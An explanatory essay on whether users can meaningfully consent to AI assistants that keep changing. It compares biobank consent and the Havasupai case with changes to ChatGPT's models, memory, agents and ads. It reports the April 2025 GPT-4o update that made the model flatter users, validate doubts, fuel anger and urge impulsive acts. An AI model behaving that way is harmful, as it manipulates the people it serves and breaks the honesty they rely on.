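# Can users meaningfully consent to AI assistants that keep changing?

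## What consent does, and how stored samples put it under strain

An AI assistant is an AI system that a person uses repeatedly for conversation and tasks. People usually give their agreement once, when they open an account or switch on a setting. But the provider keeps changing the model that writes the replies, the actions the assistant can take, and its memory, which is the information it keeps about a user from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. This raises the question of whether the user's original consent still covers the later product. Medical research faced a similar question when researchers began asking donors for blood and tissue to keep for studies that nobody had yet planned. Bioethicists responded with several new forms of consent, which can also help us think about assistants.

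Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory, its underlying model and the actions it could take. A person who had memory switched on in 2024 and kept the account until 2026 had agreed only to the earlier version. If that agreement also covers the later version, OpenAI may keep using the person's information as before; otherwise, it is doing so without the permission it needs.

### What consent does

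Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon's incision, for example, is an assault if the patient has not agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* analyzes consent as one person agreeing to another person's doing something to them, under a certain description. That description limits what the consent permits, so a man who lets a physician examine him for testicular cancer has agreed only to the touching that the examination involves. Arguments over stored samples and changing assistants are largely about how much the original description covers.

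Agreement has this effect only if it is valid, and writers on medical ethics usually give four conditions for validity. The person must have the capacity to decide; if a patient lacks it, a proxy decides or an earlier written directive applies. Whoever asks for consent must disclose the relevant facts, and the person must understand them. The choice must also be voluntary, free of coercion and other controlling pressure. Research participants keep the right to withdraw at any point.

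Nobody can disclose every fact, so courts and lawyers have used three standards for what patients must be told. Under the professional standard, doctors must mention whatever their profession customarily mentions. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from it. The reasonable-person standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find pertinent, given his or her own values. The reasonable-person standard also suggests that a later change is material if it could reasonably alter a person's decision to agree.

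Researchers violate the requirement if they lie about relevant matters or deliberately create false impressions. But if they don't mention a side effect because science has not yet found it, bioethicists generally still count the consent as informed. Even after careful disclosure, participants can fail to understand what they were told. Many volunteers in placebo-controlled trials do not realize that they may never receive the treatment under study, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit their health. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception.

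Consent normally needs some outward sign, but not protesting can be enough. A patient who holds still while a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented tacitly, because by shared convention staying silent then signals agreement. Several bioethicists regard "presumed consent" as a fiction when no such convention exists and nobody asked. Defenders of the term mean only that the person would probably have agreed if asked.

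### Authorisation and waiver

Philosophers disagree about why these conditions matter, and the disagreement affects how much an old agreement can cover. On the authorisation account, which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made dominant in bioethics, consent is an exercise of self-government in which a person understands what the other party proposes to do and authorises it. Consent depends on the quality of the person's choice, so it covers only what they actually understood. This explains why a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if the first explanation was good.

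The account also has trouble with some cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct it. The refusal is uninformed and so hardly autonomous, yet doctors may not restrain the patient and operate. Or suppose a patient receives a clear explanation but makes no effort to follow it. The resulting choice is not very autonomous, but it is not obvious that the doctor has done anything wrong.

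In *How to rethink informed consent* (2012; book first published 2007), Manson and O'Neill trace part of the difficulty to what they call the conduit/container model of communication. It treats information as stuff that flows from one party to the other, and informed consent as the transfer of enough of it. The model leaves out what the two people are doing when they speak to each other. Manson and O'Neill instead describe consent as a waiver. Norms against touching people, deceiving them or passing on their confidences apply before anyone asks for consent. A person who consents sets aside particular norms for a particular purpose, and the rest still apply. The request has to be honest, accurate, relevant and intelligible, since otherwise the person cannot tell what he or she is waiving. Manson and O'Neill conclude that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that making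 it more specific does not always make it ethically better.

Those who think the purpose of consent is to guard against abuses such as assault, deceit and coercion also ask less of disclosure than many bioethicists do. On their view, it may be enough that people can easily get the information when they suspect something is wrong. Critics cite the patient who misunderstands a good explanation. Nobody has deceived or coerced that patient, but the doctor still seems to owe another attempt at explaining. Some defenders of the abuse-prevention view accept this duty but base it on other reasons for informed consent.

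The two accounts lead to different conclusions when a person accepts a clear, honest notice without taking it in. On the authorisation account the consent is defective, because the person did not know what he or she was authorising. On the waiver account it may well be valid. The accounts also differ on how to judge a use that nobody had thought of when the person consented. Nobody can understand a study that does not yet exist, so an authorisation theorist has to ask whether the person understood and approved a wider policy that includes the new use. A waiver theorist asks whether the new use breaches a norm that the person never waived.

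### Samples that outlast the study

A biobank stores human samples and linked data for research, much of it not yet planned. In ordinary medical research, researchers describe the project when they ask people to take part. Sterling (2011), in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*, lists what the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, requires researchers to tell participants, including the purpose of the research, its duration, the procedures, the possible benefits, how confidential information will be handled and whom to contact. *The ethics of biobanking* adds the identity of the researcher and any expected burdens and risks. A biobank's staff cannot provide much of this information when a donor gives blood, because the sample will outlast the study it was collected for, and the people who use it next may not have thought of their project yet.

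According to *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, the methods, purposes, types of data and governance of the biobank can all change after a donor consents. Any of these changes can make the original description out of date, even if it was complete and honest at the time. A better technique can extract information that nobody could previously get from the same sample, and a new governing body can apply different rules about who gets access.

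The strict approach is to ask every donor again for each new use of their sample. This is slow and expensive, and *Challenges in biobank governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* warns that it could drastically cut the number of usable samples. Research on stored blood also carries little physical risk for the donor and may have considerable value for everyone else. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* recounts that such considerations led commentators to doubt that the consent procedure for clinical trials could work for biobanks at all, and to propose a single agreement that would cover future studies.

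Research on stored samples poses little physical risk, but information from a sample can expose a donor or a whole group the donor belongs to. The usual research protections developed around drug trials and surgery. In one American case, donors and researchers came to disagree sharply over what their agreement had covered.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people whose village, Supai, lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University whom the tribe had long trusted, for help with an epidemic of diabetes. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, reports that 45% of the men and half of the women had the disease. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia,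 but Martin told her the tribe would not be interested. The proposal they sent to the university covered only diabetes. It included nutrition classes, a blood test to find people who had the disease or were at risk of it, and a search for gene variants that might be connected with it. Martin described the same three parts in a letter to the Tribal Council.

Between 1990 and 1994 the team drew blood from more than 200 people. The evidence of what those people agreed to is mixed. About 100 signed a form stating that the purpose was "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia. Kevin Zuerlein, who collected those forms, recalled telling each donor that the project was about diabetes, while also mentioning schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. Daniel Benyshek took over in 1991. He saw that people were wary of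 signing papers, so he asked only for oral consent. He told donors that the study was about diabetes. Markow maintains that Benyshek did collect written forms and that they were lost when she moved to another university.

Researchers had recently linked a gene variant to diabetes among the Pima, another Arizona people, but the Havasupai turned out not to have it. Researchers kept using the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, without going back to the donors for permission. Markow also shared samples, some with identifying details, with laboratories outside the university. *Indian Givers*, in Phoenix New Times, reported that the plaintiffs in the later lawsuit counted 23 papers, articles and dissertations based on the blood. Drabiak-Syed places 15 of them outside diabetes research.

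The tribe found out in 2003, when Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student who had given blood herself, to a doctoral presentation. She heard an analysis of population history and asked the speaker whether he had permission to use Havasupai blood. He had assumed that Markow had obtained it. The findings hurt members of the tribe, although nobody had been physically injured. In the New York Times report that Turtle Talk reprinted as *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), members describe how the finding of a migration from Asia conflicted with their tradition that the Havasupai originated in the canyon as its guardians. Some feared for the tribe's rights to its land. The tribe banished university employees from the reservation.

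In the lawsuits that followed, a federal court dismissed the informed consent claim in 2005. The court reasoned that the donors knew someone was drawing their blood, and that consent to a physical contact stands even if a false statement induced it, provided the person knows what the contact is. In effect, the court treated the blood draw as what the donors had agreed to. Drabiak-Syed objects that they had agreed to a project, of which the blood draw was one step. The litigation then concerned a procedural question, whether the plaintiffs had given proper notice of their claims, which Judge Johnsen's opinion addressed in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, return the remaining 151 samples and help with scholarships and funding for a clinic. Mello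 and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, observed that the settlement left the underlying question for genetic research open.

Markow has always held that she had permission for wider studies. The science writer Ricki Lewis came to suspect that the press had made Markow a scapegoat, and first said so in PLOS's *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent*. Lewis later argued that the wrongs the tribe alleged had never happened. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* replied that Lewis had talked at length to Markow but did not appear to have quoted any Havasupai.

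Much of the commentary treats two problems as one, though they need different remedies. Markow planned to study schizophrenia from the start. She had a grant from a schizophrenia research charity when the blood collection began, and the first Havasupai project she sent to the university's ethics board was a schizophrenia study. The researchers could have told every donor about it in 1990, and that disclosure would have been enough. The student's dissertation, however, used microsatellite markers, which are counts of short repeats in the DNA, and by PLOS's account these were not available when the Havasupai gave blood. No consent form could have described that analysis in advance. Either the first agreement had to allow for unknown methods, or someone had to go back to Supai and ask. Sterling thinks the researchers should have gone back.

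The authorisation and waiver accounts agree about the donors who gave only oral consent. These donors heard about diabetes, so they authorised diabetes research and released the researchers from no other obligation. The people who signed the form are a harder case. An authorisation theorist would look at what they understood, which by most reports was a diabetes study. A waiver theorist would consider the form's broad wording together with the narrow explanation, and ask what the researchers could honestly take the donors to have permitted. Neither would treat the signature as decisive. Stanford Law School's report on the settlement, *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*, makes a similar point on practical grounds, that a form alone may neither ensure that people understand the uses of their samples nor protect the researchers.

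### Forms of consent for uses not yet known

Bioethicists distinguish the main forms of consent by how much the first agreement covers and by when, if ever, the donor gets another say. Blanket and broad consent both involve a single agreement. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* explains that they differ because, under broad consent, an ethics committee checks that each later use stays within the biobank's scope. Teaching slides from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, add, from work by Christine Grady and colleagues, that the biobank also keeps donors informed about what it is doing wherever feasible.

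| Form | What the person agrees to | What it would have meant for the Havasupai blood |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One described study or use, with a new request for each further one | The diabetes study only; a migration study needs its own request |
| Blanket consent | Any future use, without limits | Any study, by anyone |
| Broad consent | A limited range of future uses not yet specified, under stated conditions and oversight | Medical research, for example, with a committee reviewing each new study |
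| Tiered consent | Separate yes-or-no choices for separate categories of use | Perhaps yes to diabetes, no to mental illness and no to ancestry |
| Ongoing re-consent | The present arrangement, with a new request when something relevant changes | A return to Supai before a new purpose or method |

Meta consent lets people decide in advance how they want to be asked about each category of future use. *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* gives the example of a donor who gives broad consent to all research at certain institutions but insists on a separate request for every genomic or privately funded study. Dynamic consent is an online system through which people receive information and revise their choices over time. Some researchers treat it as a feature of meta consent, though a biobank could run such a system without letting donors choose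 how they are asked for consent.

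## What changes in an assistant after the user agrees

Each of these forms of consent depends on someone noticing when a new use begins. This is fairly easy with stored blood, since somebody has to take the sample out of the freezer. An assistant changes while the person is using it, often with no visible sign. Four things can change: the model and its manner, what the provider keeps about the user, what the assistant can do or connect to, and what the provider does with the data. It helps to consider these separately because a person could reasonably welcome one change and refuse another, and because they reach the user in different ways.

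### The model and its manner

ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's computers, and the app on a user's phone mostly sends messages and displays replies. OpenAI can therefore replace a model without the user installing or accepting anything, and its *ChatGPT release notes* show that it does so routinely. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, 2026, conversations started with them continued with GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4. Three months later, conversations with GPT-5.2 moved to GPT-5.5. OpenAI generally keeps an old model available for 90 days after releasing its successor. It added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it in February 2026.

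Some changes override a choice the user has already made. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two settings, and by mistake at a third, called Extended. For 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than it was supposed to give them. In March OpenAI removed a conversational style called "Nerdy" and moved the people who had picked it to the default personality.

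OpenAI can also change how a model behaves while keeping its name. By early May 2025, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. One update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had validated people's doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

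The flattery came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

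OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. On the night of Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version for everyone.

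OpenAI did not actively announce the update because it expected the difference to be fairly subtle. It could have told people that the model's personality was changing, but it could not have warned them about the flattery, which, like an undiscovered side effect, it had not yet recognized. The update's good reception in the trial doesn't show that users consented to the change, since a person can like an answer without wanting an assistant that flatters them.

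OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI had expanded this memory two weeks earlier, so the person in the running example would have encountered the expanded memory and the sycophancy together.

### What ChatGPT remembered from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory feature with a small group of users in February 2024, launched it that April and had extended it to free accounts by September. OpenAI told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. For instance, if a user mentioned a toddler who loves jellyfish and later asked for help with the child's birthday card, it might suggest a jellyfish in a party hat.

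ChatGPT kept these details as separate notes, which OpenAI calls saved memories. Users could read the notes, delete any of them or switch the feature off, and from September 2024 ChatGPT told them when it had updated a memory. OpenAI said that it might use memories to improve its models unless the user turned that off. It also said that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. People who had memory on in 2024 had therefore agreed to something fairly easy to picture, a list of notes that they could inspect and that ChatGPT would sometimes add to unprompted.

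On April 10, 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from the list of saved memories to all of a user's past conversations. ChatGPT would now also draw on "chat history", meaning insights gathered from earlier chats. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's later history of the feature, this was the first version of what the company calls dreaming, a background process that selects what to carry forward from old conversations.

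People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out. OpenAI did not state the default for everyone else, but its wording implies that the new setting was on for people who already had memory on, as the person in the running example did. OpenAI introduced the setting with an in-app notice, telling users that ChatGPT "now remembers more of your past chats" and inviting them to ask if they wanted to change what it knew. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) reproduces the notice, which had buttons labeled "Learn more", "Not now" and "Show me". In the settings, users could turn off the use of chat history and keep saved memories.

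The change also applied to past conversations. If the person had discussed a divorce with ChatGPT in June 2024, then from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on that conversation when answering questions about other subjects, even if it had saved no note about the divorce. Similarly, new techniques can extract more information from blood samples that people have already given.

These dates apply to Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users received a lighter version that drew on recent conversations in June 2025. Smaller changes followed for paying users. In October 2025 ChatGPT began ranking saved memories by factors such as how recent they were and how often the user discussed the subject, and moving the less important ones into the background. In May 2026 it began drawing on uploaded files and, for people who had connected Gmail, on their email.

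On June 4, 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's saved-memory list with a system that builds and revises memories automatically. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went once the trip is over. OpenAI made the change because old notes went stale, and ChatGPT could keep suggesting restaurants in a city the user had left. Paying users in the United States got the system first. They got a notice in the product when it reached them and could switch back to the older list in settings.

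Users of the new system see a summary instead of the list they used to see. OpenAI explains in its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that are not displayed individually. Users can correct the summary or ask ChatGPT what it remembers. But even if they find nothing objectionable in the summary, ChatGPT may still be using information they would object to. In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, a Tom's Guide reviewer found the feature convenient and kept it on, but worried about wrong inferences. Users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact that they once stated, whereas a wrong assumption by ChatGPT may shape later answers without users ever seeing it.

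### What two audits found in saved memories

The same review says the older system mostly remembered what users explicitly told it to, and in April 2025 OpenAI described saved memories as things "you've asked it to remember". But researchers who examined real accounts found that users had seldom asked for the memories to be saved.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The team extracted all 2,050 entries written by the tool that stores saved memories, which came from 65 of the users. They then searched the user's message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without a detected request.

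They also classified the entries using the definitions in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They classed 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. At least one special-category entry was stored for 54% of participants, and 35% had health information in memory. About half of all entries recorded psychological information, most often a wish or a goal, but sometimes a fear or a feeling of loneliness.

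Most entries accurately reflected what people had written, but some overstated it. For example, one user's request for bands like Nirvana became the note "User likes Nirvana."

The percentages for data types are estimates based on GPT-4o's labels. In a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. The 96% could be somewhat too high, because a keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways. The search terms that Dash and colleagues list are all English, although 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

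A larger audit from September 2026 makes a big error of that sort unlikely. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of memory entries automatically. They used 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An open-weight language model, run on the researchers' own computers, identified personal health information in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the 7,051 memory entries.

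The 41% figure should be read with caution, because nearly two thirds of those entries were classed as a user's age, gender or occupation, given as context for a health question. When the same model scored all the entries for privacy risk, it put 82% in the lowest class, for entries with no personal health data or only general content. That leaves about 18% with health information of any concern. The more sensitive groups were much smaller, with 135 entries about stigmatized conditions such as mental illness or drug use, and 125 about symptoms. Zaman and Hoque also warn that ChatGPT can record a passing complaint as a lasting trait. In one example, with details changed for privacy, a memory says that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough".

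OpenAI told users in 2024 that ChatGPT might pick up details itself, so automatic saving alone doesn't show that ChatGPT went beyond what they had accepted. The health entries are harder to reconcile with what users were told, because OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unless asked, and both audits found many of them. Even if all 84 requested entries in the European and American sample had held special-category data, dozens of unrequested entries would have held it too.

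Both audits measured the earlier saved-memory system, not the use of chat history that began in 2025 or the system of June 2026. Repeating the audits may now be difficult because Zaman and Hoque report that the new system hides individual entries by default and that, to the best of their knowledge, users can no longer export those entries with their data.

### New actions and new uses of the data

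In 2024 the person in the running example had an assistant that mainly answered questions. Starting in June 2026, ChatGPT on the web could send email for paying users who had connected Gmail or Outlook. In August it began working on some websites that require a login, where it can book an appointment or fill in a form. In September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a task between conversations, for some subscribers to its more expensive plans.

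Users have more say over these changes than over a new model. They have to connect an account, sign in to a website or create the dot, and OpenAI has ChatGPT ask for confirmation before steps such as a payment on one of those websites. But a connection can gain new uses later. Someone might have linked Gmail so that ChatGPT could find a lost message. When ChatGPT began using email to personalize answers in May 2026, the existing link was enough, and OpenAI announced no new request for permission. In March, by contrast, people who used the Dropbox or Notion connection had to reconnect before ChatGPT could use the updated version, which added the ability to make changes in those apps.

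Default settings can change as well. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the default permission for new connections to health records, so that ChatGPT can use the records when relevant without asking each time. It did so because more than 70% of users had already chosen this option. New users who want a different permission now have to find the setting.

An agent can also do things that the user approved only in outline. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent sends the user's address to one restaurant and, when that booking fails, tries another, but the first restaurant still has the address.

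A provider can change how it uses a user's data without changing anything the user sees. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether an account belongs to someone under 18, partly from the times of day the person is active and their patterns of use. In February it began testing ads in the United States on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. It can choose ads based on the current conversation and, if the user has ad personalization on, past chats and memories. OpenAI says advertisers never see the chats and receive only aggregate figures, and that during the test it kept ads out of conversations about health and politics.

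If the person in the running example was on the Free plan, the note ChatGPT saved about their toddler to help with birthday cards could now help select an advertisement. Of the four kinds of change, this is the closest to the Havasupai case, because only the purpose of the material changes.

### How far the comparison with a biobank holds

Jenkins and colleagues object that under existing systems users consent once, for a specified purpose, while a provider may later combine their stored information in ways nobody foresaw. Bioethicists made the same complaint about stored biological samples. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent that passed an audit may behave differently after an update or a change to its tools. A person's chats and memories are therefore like a sample, and each new model, memory system or use of the data is like a future study. The analogy is weaker in three respects.

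Research on a stored sample can hurt its donor, as it hurt the Havasupai, but only through what researchers find and publish. An assistant affects its user directly. In April 2025, ChatGPT's replies strengthened the doubts and anger that users brought to it. A changed assistant could even affect how its user judges the next change.

Providers also sell their assistants. Markow had a research grant and a career to think of, but the Havasupai were not her customers. OpenAI decides which changes to ChatGPT to release, and it earns money when people pay for ChatGPT or see advertisements in it.

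The user also benefits directly. Someone with memory on can get a better restaurant suggestion the same evening, whereas a donor may never benefit from a study that uses their blood. In its own evaluations, OpenAI found that the 2026 system was better at recalling relevant facts about users and keeping those facts up to date. Many users would probably have agreed to the new system, but that alone would only be presumed consent.

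| In a biobank | Nearest counterpart in ChatGPT | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The chats, files and memories in a person's account | The user adds to them with almost every conversation |
| Future study | A new model, memory system, action or use of the data | The user deals with the result directly, and may gain or suffer from it at once |
| Ethics committee | OpenAI's tests and release decisions | Outside testers examine some models, but the company that sells the product decides |
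| Withdrawal | Deleting chats and memories, switching memory off or closing the account | Switching memory off leaves old chats in place and does not bring back an earlier model |

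## The case that users cannot meaningfully consent

A person who switched on ChatGPT's memory in 2024 could not have known that it would later draw on all their past conversations, or that it might help choose the advertisements they saw. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to a system that changes in this way. One argument is that nobody can know in advance what such a system will become, so even perfect disclosure would leave the user uninformed. The other is that the facts already available are too many for one person to manage. Shorter notices and fewer decisions might ease the second problem, but not the first.

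### The argument from ignorance

The argument from ignorance starts from one of the usual conditions for valid consent:

1. Consent is valid only if the person understands what he or she is agreeing to.
2. Someone who agrees to an assistant that keeps changing is agreeing to its later versions as well as the present one.
3. Nobody can know at that moment what the later versions will be like.
4. So the person does not understand a large part of what he or she is agreeing to.
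5. So the consent is invalid, at least for the later versions.

If this is right, a user who carefully read every notice in 2024 was no better able to consent to the 2026 product than one who read none.

Steinberg argues for the third premise in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). Some AI systems can change how they operate over time, so when we consent, we cannot know what we are agreeing to for the future. Steinberg calls this the problem of radical ignorance and infers that informed consent is impossible for certain kinds of AI. However, he thinks suitable institutions can make imperfectly informed consent valid.

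ChatGPT fits Steinberg's description only in part. OpenAI decides when to replace a model or start showing advertisements, and may know about a change well before users do. In those cases only the users are ignorant, and OpenAI could tell them its plans. Memory is closer to a case of radical ignorance, because ChatGPT selects most of what it remembers about a person without being asked, and those memories then shape its replies. OpenAI also did not foresee ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025.

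Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, apply a similar argument to generative AI. They describe a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could imitate the actor endorsing a politician, giving financial advice or delivering hate speech, and no consent form could list everything it might say. They also cite the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant. The customers knew what they had bought, but could hardly have guessed what Target would infer from it. An assistant that remembers years of conversations could allow similar inferences.

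Pistilli and Trevelin think the problem gets worse over time. A person can agree in a moment, but once a developer has trained a model on their data, removing its influence may require retraining the model. Some researchers are developing "machine unlearning" methods, one of which splits the training data into parts so that developers can remove data more selectively. These methods are hard to apply to very large models, and they cannot take back content that a model has already produced. The developer also keeps adjusting the model, which takes it further from what the person agreed to. Agreeing now can also leave people with fewer choices later, for instance if they share their financial history and a lender's algorithm then classifies them as a bad risk.

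Many of these examples involve people who never agreed to anything, such as those whose photographs Clearview AI collected from websites for its facial recognition tool. Such cases provide little evidence about whether a user who did agree gave valid consent. Pistilli and Trevelin also praise Apple's health software, which asks for explicit consent and lets users control what data they share, with whom and for what purpose. So they do not think consent must fail wherever a company uses AI.

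Bioethicists had already debated consent to unknown future uses in the case of biobanks. *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (Hofmann, 2009) examines four reasons for accepting broad consent: the research is valuable, the risk is low, broad consent respects people's autonomy, and it matches what researchers already do. Supporters also require that the biobank handle information safely, that donors be able to withdraw, and that an ethics board approve any expansion of the research. Hofmann considers the arguments flawed and the conditions either too strict to allow any research or too weak to address the important ethical problems.

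A similar dilemma arises with assistants. If OpenAI could release only updates whose effects it could fully describe in advance, it could release hardly any. If an update only had to pass OpenAI's own checks, the sycophantic update would have qualified. Large benefits and low risks may be good reasons to make a change, but they do not show that anyone agreed to it. However, Hofmann does not draw the argument's conclusion, and does not deny that people can authorise future research on material they donate.

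### Ordinary consent without full knowledge

If valid consent required knowing everything that would follow, very little ordinary consent would be valid. Patients agree to operations without knowing how well they will recover. People take jobs without knowing what their manager will ask of them in three years, and marry without knowing how their spouse will change. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) point out in *Online consent* that we make many of our most important decisions without knowing the odds. We do not ordinarily think this makes our consent suspect.

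Some medical decisions involve ignorance that no doctor can remove. A woman who agrees to be a surrogate mother cannot know how she will feel about handing over the child, and the pregnancy may change what she wants. Daniel Villiger, whose work is the subject of Fyfe and Lanphier's *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025), argues that informed consent can remain valid even when people cannot fully anticipate an experience that may change them. The woman can understand that she does not know how she will feel and still decide to take the risk. If her ignorance made consent impossible, doctors would presumably have to turn her away, denying her the choice that the consent requirement is meant to protect.

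This defence requires the doctor to be open about what nobody knows. An assistant's provider would likewise have to tell users at the start that the product will change in ways the provider cannot yet describe. A user who hears only about the current features has no reason to think about the unknown ones, and so has not knowingly accepted the risk.

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous. On this view, the person in the running example acted autonomously when they switched on memory, whatever they failed to foresee. But Taylor holds that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, and that ignorance can undermine consent. So he rejects a common explanation of the first premise, that uninformed choices are not really a person's own, but not the premise itself.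 A sceptic could accept everything Taylor says about autonomy and still deny that the person consented to the memory system of 2026.

### Unknown outcomes and unknown permissions

Surgical patients know what they are agreeing to, but users can't know this about some changes to an assistant. A patient can consent to having her gallbladder removed without knowing whether the wound will become infected, because she knows what the surgeon may do. If the surgeon also takes a piece of her liver for research, she has not consented to that, even if it does her no harm.

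Employment is a closer comparison, because the employer fills in many details later. A new bookkeeper may not know which clients she will have or what software she will use. The job still has limits, and her employer could not cite the contract as permission to read her medical records.

Users of assistants face both kinds of ignorance. The flattery of April 2025 was mostly an unknown outcome, since people had agreed to use a chatbot and it began to answer badly. But the expansion of memory that month and the advertisements of 2026 each put people's information to a new use. Even someone who predicted exactly how these changes would turn out would not have permitted them by agreeing to a list of notes. A waiver theorist would probably say the same, because someone who lets an assistant remember a toddler's love of jellyfish has not waived the norms against using private conversations for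 advertising.

The argument from ignorance is therefore weak in cases that nobody could have predicted, such as the flattery, because unknown outcomes are a normal part of consent. It is stronger against new uses of a person's information, but these can often be foreseen. A company can name advertising in advance as a possible use, or ask again when it begins. If it does neither, the old agreement doesn't cover the new use, but the user could have consented if the company had asked.

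Sceptics can answer that the line between an act and its outcome depends on how we describe the act. If the person agreed to "an assistant that OpenAI will keep changing", then the advertisements are just one outcome of that agreement. But a description this wide amounts to blanket consent, and it permits so much that the person can hardly have understood it. A very narrow description would require a new request for consent at almost every update. Anyone who defends a single lasting agreement has to find a description between the two.

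### Too many decisions for one person

Even if providers described every change accurately, users would still have to read and understand the descriptions. Privacy law places a similar burden on people by giving them rights such as notice and consent and leaving them to weigh the costs and benefits of sharing their data. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this approach privacy self-management, and in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) he argues that the resulting consent is often not meaningful. Most people do not read privacy policies, and those who do often fail to understand them or lack the background knowledge to choose well. Biases in decision-making can distort even an informed choice.

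*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) gives figures on the length of privacy policies. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor found that the average policy was 2,514 words long, and estimated that reading such policies would take a person about 201 hours a year. Ten years later, the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. Shortening policies would make them easier to read and understand, but would leave out details that may matter.

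Expertise does not solve the problem either. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, Solove does not feel confident deciding whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge a single company properly, he would want to question its engineers, read its data transfer agreements, and examine its algorithms and their training data. He would then have to do the same for thousands of other companies.

The effects of these decisions also add up. Pistilli and Trevelin, drawing on Solove's work, note that many privacy harms emerge only gradually as companies combine data, which makes them hard to foresee when a person first shares something. The person in the running example might have accepted the note about the toddler, then the use of old conversations, and then advertisements in return for a free service. Each step could seem reasonable to someone who would have refused outright if asked in 2024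 to accept an advertising system that could draw on two years of their conversations.

Asking for consent more often adds to the burden on users. Solove observes that people click "accept" on cookie banners, the tracking notices on websites, just to make them go away. Ella Corren, in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* (2023), proposes that regulators count the burden of consent on individuals, as they already count the burden of regulation on firms.

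Solove's argument relies heavily on the number of organisations that handle a person's data, whereas an assistant is one service that the person may use every day. Someone who would never study a shopping website's settings might reasonably spend an hour on ChatGPT's. This reply works less well for agents, because an agent may pass its user's information to many other organisations, each with its own terms.

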